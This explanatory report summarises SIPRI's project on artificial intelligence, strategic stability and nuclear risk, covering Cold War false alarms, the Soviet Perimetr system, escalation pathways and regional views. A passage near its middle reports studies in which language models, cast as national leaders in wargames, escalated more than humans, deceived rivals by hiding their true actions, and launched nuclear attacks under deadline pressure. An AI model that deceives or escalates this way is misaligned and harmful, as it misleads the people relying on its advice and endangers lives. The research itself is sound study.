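# SIPRI's research on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk

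## What did SIPRI study, and how?

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute founded in 1966, studies conflict, armaments, arms control and disarmament. In its two-year project "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability", funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, SIPRI examined whether advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might become the object of an arms race among nuclear-armed states and how they might affect the chance of nuclear war.

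The project produced four publications. Three are essay collections that share the title *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Vincent Boulanin edited the Euro-Atlantic volume of May 2019, which had 14 contributors. Lora Saalman edited the East Asian volume of October 2019, with 13, and Petr Topychkanov edited the South Asian volume of April 2020, with eight. The three editors and two SIPRI colleagues, Fei Su and Moa Peldán Carlsson, then wrote the concluding report of June 2020, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Carnegie has also funded later work, including Chernavskikh and Palayer's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025).

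SIPRI had already published a book on the subject in 1987, when the United States was planning a missile shield under its Strategic Defense Initiative. *Arms and Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Allan Din, covered topics ranging from the software problems of missile defence to an expert system for nuclear arms control. SIPRI describes it as the first broad overview of machine intelligence in international security. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen published a SIPRI study that mapped autonomy in weapon systems. By then, diplomats were debating autonomous weapons under a convention on conventional arms, which left the nuclear implications largely unexamined.

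SIPRI studied the subject mostly through workshops. It held one in Stockholm in May 2018, one in Beijing in September 2018 with a Chinese partner institute, one in Colombo in February 2019 with a Sri Lankan partner institute, and a cross-regional one in New York. At the workshops, AI specialists met scholars and practitioners of arms control and nuclear strategy. In Stockholm and Beijing, participants listened to panels, then discussed in small groups how military AI could destabilize relations between nuclear powers and what could be done about it. Most of the essays were developed from talks at these meetings.

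For the concluding report, SIPRI added studies of eight countries based on open sources. The countries were the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. SIPRI left out Israel because its government neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. This choice is practical, but it leaves a gap in coverage. The report's preface names the Middle East as a region of growing nuclear rivalry, and the region gets no volume of its own.

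This method yields organized expert judgement. The authors had no access to classified systems, ran no experiments and did not estimate the probability of nuclear war. Boulanin said in SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for the concluding report, that answers about when and how AI will enter nuclear forces "can only be speculative" because governments have not been open about their plans. Openness also varies by country. Topychkanov observes that researchers in India and Pakistan generally avoid writing about how their own country's weapons might go off or go astray, since that could look like exposing a weakness.

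The regional design also calls for some caution. SIPRI started from the hypothesis that AI would affect each region differently, then organized the workshops and volumes by region. Three groups asked about three regions will probably describe three different situations, even if the hypothesis is false. The volumes also describe the technology of 2018 to 2020, chiefly image recognition and autonomous vehicles. Language models that write software and carry out long tasks came later, so any statement in these texts about what AI cannot do may be out of date.

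### The terms

Strategic stability is central to the project. Boulanin and colleagues define it narrowly, as a state of affairs in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first or to build up its nuclear forces. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have that ability and know it, a first strike is suicidal. Stability therefore depends heavily on confidence, and a government can lose confidence in its second strike even if all its missiles are intact. SIPRI uses "nuclear risk" to mean the likelihood that somebody uses nuclear weapons.

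Early warning means the satellites, radars and software that detect an incoming attack. Nuclear command and control covers the people, procedures and communications through which a state decides to use nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. SIPRI counts both as parts of a "nuclear weapon system", along with warheads and missiles. This matters because AI is more likely to be used in the software around a warhead than in the warhead itself.

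Machine learning and autonomy are different things, though easy to confuse. Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program finds statistical patterns in past data, instead of engineers writing the rules by hand. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. A ballistic missile in flight is autonomous but doesn't need machine learning, and a machine-learning program that labels satellite photographs for an analyst may have little or no autonomy. The worry specific to machine learning is opacity. Designers can see a program's inputs and outputs but struggle to trace how it gets from one to the other, so they cannot be sure how it will treat data unlike its training data.

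Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or operators did not intend. The term comes from AI safety research, and the SIPRI project does not define it. The project's concluding report covers only "narrow" AI, meaning software built for particular tasks.

### Automation before AI

The research starts with the Cold War for two reasons. Contributors to Boulanin's volume broadly agreed that AI aggravates old nuclear dangers more than it creates new ones. Historians can also study declassified records of what went wrong with earlier warning systems, whereas nobody outside government can inspect today's.

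The United States and the Soviet Union began automating parts of their nuclear forces in the 1960s to give leaders more time to decide. Computers could move radar data to decision makers faster than clerks could. Both countries adopted "launch on warning", a posture that allows leaders to fire their missiles once sensors detect an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified American documents, reports that warning satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a missile attack. For missiles from submarines close to the American coast, one warning system gave three to seven minutes.

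According to Boulanin and colleagues, both governments considered automating command decisions only where people would be physically unable to decide: in missile defence, where an interceptor has to launch immediately, and after an attack that had killed the leadership. Otherwise, people checked the computers' output, and on at least three occasions it was fortunate that they did.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning centre, showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a later National Security Archive posting. The same picture appeared at the headquarters of the bomber and missile forces and at the Pentagon's command centre. Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though without the president aboard. Officers checked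 the raw data from satellites and radars, found no sign of an attack and called off the alert. Press reports at the time blamed a technician for loading the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion. It says that software simulating an attack had passed into the live display during testing, and that NORAD's commander later admitted nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

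A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. NORAD's computers sent out routine messages that normally showed "000" missiles launched. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so the messages showed first two missiles and then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. Again the sensors showed nothing unusual, and commanders stood the crews down. Three days later, the error came back while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault, and the bombers went on alert a second time.

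During one of these alarms, a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, by phone at about three in the morning. By the second call, the count had reached 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to ring the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. Sources disagree on the date. The Archive's 2012 collection places the incident in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, and John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, in his essay for Boulanin's volume, place it on 3 June 1980.

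In the third case, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 that five missiles were on their way from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the watch, had his team cross-check the report, but they could not tell whether it was true. He still reported it to his superiors as a false alarm, because he knew the system's technical weaknesses and it made no sense to him that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

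People usually tell these stories as victories of human judgement over machines. That is fair for Petrov, but less clearly so for the American cases, which officers settled by consulting a second, independent set of sensors. Borrie notes that this safeguard was expensive and not always present on the Soviet side. Petrov guessed well, but a person with no other source of information can only guess.

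Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, told the president that another false alert might well happen, but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irretrievable step. The Stanford professor Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive reports, was less confident. He argued that if a false warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis, more nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done worse. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might notice an American alert and respond with their own, a Pentagon official would not rule it out. Three false alarms that ended safely cannot establish a failure rate, but they do show what the people in the system were meant to do.

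### Perimetr

In 1985 the Soviet Union brought into service a system that gave those people much less to do. Soviet planners feared that an American first strike could kill the leadership and cut its communications before anyone ordered a reply. Their answer was Perimetr, which Western writers call Dead Hand. No machine learning was involved. As Boulanin and colleagues and Borrie describe it, the system followed a chain of if-then conditions:

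1. The leadership turns the system on, presumably in a crisis, and a preliminary command prepares the nuclear forces to accept a launch order. If nobody turns it on, nothing else follows.
2. The system checks whether a nuclear weapon has hit Soviet soil, using sensors that measure seismic shock, radiation and air pressure.
3. If one has, the system checks the communications link to the war room of the Soviet General Staff. If the link works, the system does nothing, since people who can order a strike are presumably alive and in charge.
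4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whichever officers are on duty in a bunker deep underground, past all the usual layers of command.
5. Those officers can then fire signal rockets, which radio launch orders to missile silos, submarines and bombers.

A human therefore acts at the beginning and the end, and rules govern the steps in between. The third step is the weakest inference, because a broken cable looks the same from the bunker as a dead general staff. The only safeguard in the chain against confusing the two is the requirement of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.

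Boulanin and colleagues use "Perimetr" and "Dead Hand" as names for the same system, whereas Borrie uses "Perimetr" for the signal rockets and "Dead Hand" for the larger arrangement that could launch them. Russia has reportedly upgraded the system since, but the SIPRI authors could not establish whether the upgrade involves AI.

There was a serious case for building Perimetr. A leader who knows that retaliation is certain has less reason to fire on an ambiguous warning, because he can switch the system on and wait. In that respect, Perimetr may have made a false alarm like Petrov's less dangerous. Oddly, the Soviet government kept it secret from the United States and so gave up whatever deterrent value it had. The Americans built signal rockets of their own but never connected them to an automatic trigger because they feared an accident.

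The journalist David Hoffman, whose history of the system SIPRI draws on, doubted that the officers in the bunker were much of a check. They had drilled the checklist over and over, their superiors had given permission in advance, and every condition on the list would have been met, so he saw little reason for them to refuse.

Borrie applies this doubt to AI using the image of a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, the other is the launch of weapons after a decision, and both have long been highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which humans still carry out, as far as outsiders know. Machine learning could lengthen the bar by giving leaders better information sooner. It could also shorten it through decision-support systems (software that sorts information or recommends actions to the person who decides) whose reasoning the operator cannot follow.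 People tend to accept an automated system's output without checking it, a habit known as automation bias that has already caused aviation accidents. Petrov had reasons to distrust his screen and the freedom to act on them. In Borrie's view, an officer who cannot reassess the software's output, or no longer tries to, is no better a safeguard than the men in the Dead Hand bunker.

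## How could military AI lead to nuclear war, in SIPRI's account?

Boulanin and colleagues begin with five ways AI could improve stability. It could make warning faster and more reliable, which would give leaders a clearer picture in the few minutes they have to decide. Machine learning could help protect nuclear forces from hackers and spot parts that are about to fail. Uncrewed submarines and other delivery systems that are hard to destroy would make a state more confident that it could retaliate. War games could become more instructive. For example, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an online game, SIGNAL, to study how players with different weapons, including low-yield nuclear ones, act in a crisis. Software that analyses satellite photographs could help inspectors, and even private groups, check whether states are complying with arms control treaties.

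AI is difficult to use for treaty verification. A program has to learn from large amounts of good data, and a cheating state could feed it misleading data. Because machine learning is opaque, inspectors may not trust a program's finding that a state has cheated, and the accused government has a strong incentive to reject it.

Much of the list can also look threatening to a rival state. Sensors that warn of an attack can also find targets for one, and an uncrewed submarine that reassures its owner may alarm a neighbour. Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to feel safer make its rival feel less safe.

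### Four uses that could weaken deterrence

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to destroy because an enemy has to find them first. Some scholars fear that AI will end this protection, because a state could use large numbers of cheap autonomous vessels to detect and follow submarines across much of the ocean. A single surprise attack could then destroy the submarines, their owner's surest means of retaliation.

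Naval experts regard this scenario with "extreme scepticism", according to a 2016 *RUSI Journal* article by Gates that Boulanin and colleagues cite. Water mutes and distorts the signals that give a submarine away, and better software cannot recover a signal that never reached the sensor. The vessels also have to be in the right place in an enormous ocean.

The danger is more serious at chokepoints, the narrow waters that some submarines must cross to reach their patrol areas. A line of autonomous vessels there would only have to detect a passing submarine, not search the ocean for it. Following the submarine afterwards would be much harder, since crews train to shake off pursuers. China, France, India and the United Kingdom are most at risk, because they have few missile submarines and must send them along routes that an enemy could watch.

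Worry about the vulnerability of submarines has since spread to the United States. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that treats AI-aided submarine hunting as a threat to the American fleet. The report also argues for buying mobile land-based missiles, and the case for them is stronger if submarines look vulnerable. Chernavskikh and Palayer still expect the main retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to survive an attack in the near term, but they consider small arsenals more exposed.

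AI could also help a state attack nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Boulanin and colleagues mention missiles better at getting through air defences, stealthy uncrewed aircraft, and cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. A government that expects to lose its nuclear forces this way has a reason to build more of them, or to use them early.

Something close to this happened in May 2025. Su and colleagues recount that India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles, which have AI-based guidance, during its conflict with Pakistan. One strike hit an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons. The case illustrates the danger well, but AI's part was small, because a missile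 that fast aimed at that base would have caused nearly the same alarm without AI guidance.

Missile defence can have a similar effect. AI could help a defender detect and track incoming missiles, and keep enemy ships and aircraft out of a region. A rival that no longer expects its conventional forces to get through may turn to low-yield nuclear weapons or build weapons that evade the defences. Boulanin and colleagues connect American missile defence to Russian and Chinese work on underwater drones and hypersonic gliders, which can manoeuvre and fly at more than five times the speed of sound.

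The remaining use of military AI is to deliver nuclear weapons autonomously. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that could carry a nuclear warhead. Such a vehicle could malfunction, or an enemy could hack or deceive it, while no human directly controls it. American military leaders have repeatedly rejected arming uncrewed vehicles with nuclear weapons. But a state that doubts its existing forces would get through enemy defences might accept the risk.

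In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues thought that the latest AI would take many years, if not decades, to become real military capability. That forecast now looks mistaken. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026) lists nuclear and nuclear-related systems that are thought to use AI already, including China's DF-26 missile, the production of India's Agni missiles, and sensor pods on American B-52 bombers. American national laboratories use OpenAI's models. Most of the uses concern guidance, surveillance, manufacturing or maintenance, and none of the examples involves software deciding to launch. Much of the evidence comes from technical journals, the media and industry.

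### Fear of a rival's AI

A state can react to a rival's AI before the rival has deployed any. Satellites can count missile silos, but nobody can count software from orbit, and an autonomous drone looks much like a remotely piloted one. AI also has so many uses that a rival's investment in it could mean almost anything. A worried government can therefore overestimate a threat, and its rival has no easy way to prove it wrong. Boulanin and colleagues expect five possible reactions:

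1. **Joining a race for military AI.** A state afraid of falling behind may lower its safety standards and field software too early.
2. **Building more or better nuclear weapons.** This suits a country that cannot keep up in AI. Russian strategists have openly discussed it as an answer to American conventional technology.
3. **Changing nuclear doctrine.** China or India, for example, could abandon no first use, the pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack.
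4. **Putting nuclear weapons on higher alert.** Leaders would then have less time to think in a crisis. Workshop participants doubted that AI alone would cause this, and expected it only where relations were already getting much worse.
5. **Automating retaliation**, along the lines of the Soviet Perimetr system. Boulanin and colleagues think no major nuclear power would seriously consider full automation, but they note that no formal agreement forbids it.

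Except for the race, there is little evidence that AI is already causing these reactions. By 2020, six nuclear-armed states had published ambitious AI plans, but none of the plans clearly linked AI to nuclear deterrence. Chernavskikh and Palayer think China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to concern about advanced American conventional weapons, which they expect to become more autonomous. Open sources hardly support a stronger claim than that.

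### Accidental escalation

SIPRI classifies the ways a crisis could lead to nuclear use by what people intended. In accidental escalation, an unplanned action causes a conflict to cross a recognized threshold. In inadvertent escalation, someone acts intentionally but does not foresee that the adversary will consider a threshold crossed. In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses the threshold.

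The accidental route begins with speed. Suppose one side uses software to find and rank targets, so that its commanders can strike in minutes instead of hours. The other side now has less time to respond, so it automates its own warning and response. The first side then faces a faster opponent and has to automate further. Each step makes sense for the state that takes it, but together they reduce the time for human judgement that the software was supposed to provide, until a technical fault can do its damage before anyone steps in.

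This loop has a limit, because software cannot shorten a ballistic missile's flight. Once a missile is in the air, faster processing can only help the people waiting for the results. Time pressure is worst during the conventional fighting beforehand, when commanders on both sides decide quickly and leaders may have to judge a nuclear warning while the fighting continues.

People also supervise machines badly in several ways, the best known being automation bias, or trusting a system too much. Operators can also trust a system too little, and ignore good information or override the system on a false assumption. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship equipped with the Aegis combat system, which shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. They also describe an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which a person who has been watching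 an automated system has to take over in an emergency and cannot grasp the situation in time. They blame this problem for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on their own side.

It is difficult to fix both failures, because training operators to trust a system more makes automation bias more likely, while training them to doubt it increases the risk of another error like that of the *Vincennes*. Stanislav Petrov was right to distrust his screen in 1983, but keeping a person in charge does not guarantee that they will judge correctly when to trust the machine.

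Workshop participants in Stockholm and New York discussed what would happen if a warning system based on machine learning wrongly reported an attack, as Petrov's system did, and commanders had minutes to decide whether to launch. Some thought the commanders might well believe the report. Such a system would probably detect launches better than today's, so operators would see less need to check it.

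A Russian expert disagreed, saying that Petrov incidents "actually happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have procedures for them. He said these states would not launch based on a warning from a single system, or even a single type of system. If they used machine learning, they would probably combine several warning systems with different algorithms and training data.

Other participants replied that some states might lack the money or the will for such safeguards, and they repeatedly named North Korea. But North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor operationally deployed nuclear weapons at the time, so a false alarm there seemed unlikely outside a deep crisis. Another objection, which applies to rich states too, is that as warning systems grow more complex, operators may be unable to tell whether an alert comes from an attack, a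 fault or a hacker.

Redundancy works only if the systems fail independently. They did in 1979 and 1980, when computer faults at the American warning centre left the radars and satellites unaffected. Two machine-learning systems may be less independent than they look, even with different training data. Neither can learn from a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one, so both would have to rely on missile tests and simulations and could share the same blind spots.

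### Inadvertent and deliberate escalation

Nuclear war could start inadvertently if a state misjudges the purpose or payload of an adversary's autonomous vehicle. The state may mistake a vehicle sent to gather information for a weapon, or suspect that a vehicle carrying a conventional weapon is carrying a nuclear one.

One workshop participant imagined that a non-nuclear ally of the United States loses control of a surveillance drone and does not tell Washington. Russian sensors detect an unknown object, the drone, underwater near the naval base at Murmansk, and Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American sensors detect this, and the United States does the same. Better communication could stop the escalation at almost any point, so the scenario depends as much on governments failing to communicate as on autonomy.

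There is also evidence that uncrewed vehicles can calm a dispute. In December 2016 China seized an American underwater drone and returned it about a week later, with no serious damage to relations. Boulanin and colleagues are certain that seizing a crewed submarine would have had a different outcome. Losing a machine does less political damage than losing a crew, but that may lead governments to take more chances with machines.

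A third party could deliberately create ambiguity. In one scenario, fake videos convince Americans that chemical or biological weapons have killed American soldiers in Syria, and more fakes suggest that the United States has put its nuclear forces on high alert. Boulanin and colleagues expected intelligence services to expose such fakes before anyone used a nuclear weapon, though perhaps not before tension had risen sharply. They were also reassured that a convincing fake required expertise and data, but generative AI has since removed most of that obstacle.

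Deliberate escalation could occur if a state used machine learning to search its intelligence for signs of a coming attack, found them, and struck first. A Russian expert at the workshops doubted that anyone could build such a predictor. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no examples for a program to learn from. Its designers would have to use war games, which are simpler than reality and contain their creators' assumptions about the enemy. Participants also doubted that leaders would start a nuclear war based only on such a system's prediction. Leaders would probably look for confirmation from human sources or wait for evidence of an actual launch.

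Several participants found another kind of deliberate escalation more credible. A state that is losing a conventional war, or expects to lose one, could use nuclear weapons to make up for its weakness. AI might have helped make its enemy stronger, but it would be one cause among many, and the two states would already be in a deep crisis or at war.

Boulanin and colleagues also find it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use overall, and they give political tension, poor communication and unclear signals at least equal weight. In SIPRI's press release, Saalman, a co-author, called AI technologies "enablers" and thought them unlikely to be the trigger. This judgement is reasonable, but few wars have a single cause, and AI could make nuclear war considerably more likely without being the only reason for one.

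### AI outside nuclear forces

The 2020 report dealt mainly with AI in nuclear forces, though it also covered conventional weapons. In June 2025, Chernavskikh and Palayer examined AI that is not part of any nuclear system. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have said explicitly that they will keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A state can keep that promise and still let AI shape the crisis in which its leader decides.

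Nuclear and conventional forces share some systems, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander system launches missiles with either kind of warhead. A country could interpret a cyberattack on a satellite that serves its conventional forces as the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

Chernavskikh and Palayer examine two ways AI could make this worse. One is through decision-support systems, which may describe a situation, predict what will happen or recommend an action. Even a system that only describes the situation can push a leader towards escalation through what it puts first or how it phrases a warning. Its users may not know what it left out, and they have little time to find out in a fast-moving crisis. People would still make the decision, but with less chance to exercise judgement.

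Chernavskikh and Palayer argue that AI is good at puzzles, such as calculating where a missile will land, but poor at mysteries, such as whether a government is bluffing. They also cite a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues as showing that large language models often chose more escalatory options than human participants. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead attributes the comparison with human experts to Lamparth and colleagues, who used a crisis between the United States and China, and says that Rivera and colleagues found escalatory tendencies in simplified conflicts.

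In his own, more recent experiment, Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both players stated an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. The models reasoned about each other's beliefs and tried to deceive each other, so the line between puzzles and mysteries now looks less firm. The taboo against nuclear weapons did not restrain them, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, though they sometimes reduced the violence and all-out nuclear attack was rare.

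One model seemed passive in open-ended games but would launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant it would lose. A test without time pressure would have missed this, which matters for anyone testing an AI adviser. However, the models were playing leaders in a game with winners and losers, which is a different task from advising a real president, and no humans played the same games for comparison.

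The other danger Chernavskikh and Palayer examine is autonomy in conventional weapons that can hit an enemy's nuclear forces. A state with such weapons may feel emboldened to strike, and its adversary may feel that it has to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might prompt a nuclear response. Russia did not respond to the strikes with nuclear weapons, so attacks on nuclear-related targets do not automatically lead to nuclear use.

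These risks vary by state. A hurried mistake is more dangerous if a state keeps missiles ready to launch on warning, as Russia and the United States do, than if it stores warheads apart from their launchers. The risk also depends on whether one leader can order a strike alone, as in France, Russia and the United States, or needs the agreement of others, as may be the case in China.

Chernavskikh and Palayer ask whether AI creates new nuclear risks, worsens old ones or changes the nature of escalation, but their conclusion does not choose between these answers. Most of their analysis supports the second, since automation bias and entanglement are old problems that AI could make worse. Their point that AI could change where, how and by whom critical military decisions are made comes closest to identifying something new. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, goes further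 and writes of "new potential pathways" to nuclear use. Wan traces these to military operations that span land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and to growing contact between nuclear and non-nuclear forces, so the claim is about much more than AI.

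## How do the dangers differ in the Euro-Atlantic, East Asia and South Asia?

SIPRI hypothesized that AI's effect on stability depends on the forces each state already has. As Boulanin and colleagues describe it, if the stronger of two nuclear rivals improves its forces with AI, the imbalance grows and the weaker one has more reason to doubt that it could retaliate, which reduces stability. If the weaker rival improves its forces instead, the imbalance shrinks and stability may increase, because each side is again vulnerable to the other. The result is harder to predict among three or more rivals, since reducing one imbalance can create another.

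Stability in this sense differs from safety. A weak state that automates its forces in a hurry could catch up with its rival but also make an accident more likely. Some of the regional essays focus mainly on the gap between rivals and others mainly on the risk of an accident, which explains part of their disagreement.

### The Euro-Atlantic

In his essay for Boulanin's volume, the American political scientist Michael Horowitz expects automation to go furthest in states that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He reasons that such a state fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off before they can give an order. Machines react faster than leaders, so the state has a reason to automate its early warning, put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles or keep its missiles ready for a hasty launch.

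Horowitz compares the United States with Russia. In 2016, the general in charge of the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21 bomber. In 2012, the head of Russia's long-range aviation had said Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber by the 2040s. Horowitz counts Russia as insecure because it fears American conventional forces, but it has one of the world's two largest arsenals, and he also calls it generally secure. By that standard almost every nuclear-armed state is insecure, so insecurity alone cannot explain which of them will automate.

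Horowitz worries most about conventional war. AI could let one country defeat another at machine speed, so a weaker nuclear power might let its commanders launch early in a conflict or, in the worst case, strike first. He points out that the cause is speed, so hypersonic missiles could have the same effect without AI. Horowitz (2026) still holds that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

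Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea rely on ground-based air defences to protect their most important sites. Justin Bronk, a British specialist in air power, argues that AI could weaken this protection by making uncrewed combat aircraft more effective against those defences. A country can build such aircraft faster than it can train pilots, and can use most of them in combat. By comparison, only about 55 of Britain's roughly 145 Typhoon fighters are generally available for front-line use, since training and rotation take up the rest. The uncrewed aircraft would have to pick their own targets, because an enemy would jam the links to any human controller. A government that can no longer trust its air defences may fear a disarming strike and feel pressure to use its nuclear weapons before it loses them.

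Frank Sauer, a German security researcher, argues that a change in US policy makes such conventional threats more dangerous. Drone swarms might one day find mobile missile launchers, and uncrewed ships such as the American *Sea Hunter* might follow submarines. Sauer doubts that either would upset the nuclear balance by itself. But in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States signalled that it might answer a major non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, a position Russia already held. Conventional weapons are bringing more nuclear targets within reach just as both governments treat attacks on those targets as grounds for nuclear use.

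Jean-Marc Rickli, a Swiss researcher, considers rivals' beliefs about each other's AI the greatest present danger. He quotes President Vladimir Putin's 2018 boast that nothing in the world could withstand Russia's underwater drones. An American planner may have to take such a claim seriously even if it is false.

Rickli also worries about how learning systems behave when they interact. In a 2016 contest organized by the Pentagon's research agency, programs tried to hack each other without human help. One stopped halfway through, and another repaired some damage in a way that crippled the machine it was defending. Since armies value predictability, Rickli expects less traditional organizations to adopt such weapons first. He notes that Islamic State killed up to 30 Iraqi soldiers in one week in 2017 by dropping grenades from drones. This shows how quickly cheap drones spread, but it is weak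 evidence about AI and even weaker evidence about nuclear deterrence.

Topychkanov looks at the same rivalry from the Russian side. His account of Perimetr, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation, gives people a smaller role than Borrie's, in which duty officers in a bunker take the last step. According to Topychkanov, Perimetr can go on alert automatically when its sensors report a nuclear attack. It then requests a yes or a no from the General Staff. If no answer comes, it queries the nuclear briefcase, then any command centre of the missile forces. If none of them responds, it starts the retaliation. Authorized commanders can see each change of status and cancel it.

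Russia froze Perimetr in 1995, and the commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was working again. Topychkanov doubts that it is still effective. He argues that too few Russian warheads would survive an American first strike for the mass retaliation that Perimetr is meant to order. The Soviet Union had 39,197 nuclear warheads in 1985, while Russia had about 6,850 in 2018, with 1,420 of them operationally deployed. Victor Esin, a retired Russian general, warned in 2018 that the system would be ineffective if the United States put intermediate-range missiles in Europe. In August 2019, the United States left the treaty that banned those missiles.

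Topychkanov feared that Russia might respond by planning its own limited nuclear strikes, to launch before an enemy attack. Perimetr would then matter less, and autonomous weapons such as the Poseidon underwater vehicle would matter more. In theory, people would supervise Poseidon throughout its mission through a trailing antenna. He asked how Russia could maintain that link in combat without revealing the vehicle's position, but had no answer.

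The argument about numbers is open to doubt. If only a tenth of the deployed warheads survived, Russia could still fire about 140. Poseidon also seems better suited to retaliation than to a limited strike, since Horowitz describes a vehicle that could wait off an enemy's coast indefinitely. Russia's revised doctrine of 2024 widened the list of attacks that might prompt a nuclear response, but that is different from adopting a plan to strike first.

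The workshop scenario in which an American ally loses a surveillance drone near Murmansk is set in the Euro-Atlantic. It depends on an alliance whose members do not tell each other everything, sensors that quickly detect the other side's alerts, and forces that can go on alert at short notice. Maaike Verbruggen, a Dutch researcher who wrote for Topychkanov's South Asian volume, writes that Russia keeps a significant part of its missile submarine fleet in the Arctic and that AI makes it easier to operate uncrewed sensors there, which is a reason to expect more such encounters.

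Russia faced a harsher test in June 2025, when Ukrainian drones struck Olenya, a bomber base in the Murmansk region. Its restraint offers only limited reassurance, because Russia knew who had attacked it, whereas the danger in the workshop scenario comes from not knowing.

### East Asia

Weaker states in East Asia tend to see AI as an opportunity. In the introduction to her volume, Saalman reports a prevailing view that AI is "the ultimate equalizer", which a weaker state can use to strengthen its conventional and nuclear forces. These states also fear that stronger ones will use AI to extend their lead, which gives them a second reason to invest in it.

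East Asian experts viewed automation more positively than Euro-Atlantic experts did. The Euro-Atlantic volume retells the story of Stanislav Petrov as a warning against trusting machines, whereas East Asian experts stressed that machines could decide by objective criteria, avoid human error and respond faster. The two groups may differ because they fear different mistakes. Petrov faced a false alarm, but a government with few missiles and weak early warning may be more afraid of missing a real attack. It could find a sensitive machine attractive even if the machine raised more false alarms. But objective criteria are only as good as the assumptions behind them, and Saalman expects the algorithms to reflect national biases.

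She is also concerned with signalling, the way states convey their intentions. American officials believed that Russia planned to escalate a conflict early to end it on favourable terms, and this belief seems to have contributed to the American call for low-yield nuclear weapons in 2018. China instead feared that fast, precise American weapons would destroy its command system and perhaps its arsenal. An American signal meant for Russia could therefore confirm China's worst expectations.

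When a weapon's purpose is unclear, other states find it harder to judge the intentions behind its use. China has left open whether its DF-ZF hypersonic glider will carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Some countries in the region have not made clear whether certain drones are for combat, and if one hits a vessel, it may be difficult to tell an accident from an attack. AI adds to this problem by increasing the number of uncrewed vehicles at sea and in the air, but governments could reduce much of the danger by explaining what the vehicles are for.

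China's small fleet of missile submarines is a clear example of a gap that AI could widen. Boulanin and colleagues cite an essay by Li, a contributor to Saalman's volume, among works suggesting that AI could end the submarines' protection from a first strike. The size of the fleet matters because an enemy is much more likely to sink every submarine at sea when there are only a few. If an enemy had a 30 per cent chance of finding and sinking each submarine, independently of the others, the chance of losing both of two submarines at sea would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. With eight at sea, the chance of losing them all would be 0.3 to the power of eight, or about 1 in 15,000.

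The 30 per cent figure is hypothetical, and real searches are not independent. China's submarines may all pass the same line of sensors on their way out to sea, which increases the danger. Chinese experts also see an advantage in the technology because it could help China find foreign submarines.

Cai, another contributor to Saalman's volume, takes a broader view of AI's influence on stability and distinguishes five effects: AI strengthens nuclear weapons, strengthens conventional forces, affects every part of the strategic balance, encourages behaviour that escalates conflicts, and makes states anxious. The last two are about people more than weapons, and so are close to Rickli's concern with perception.

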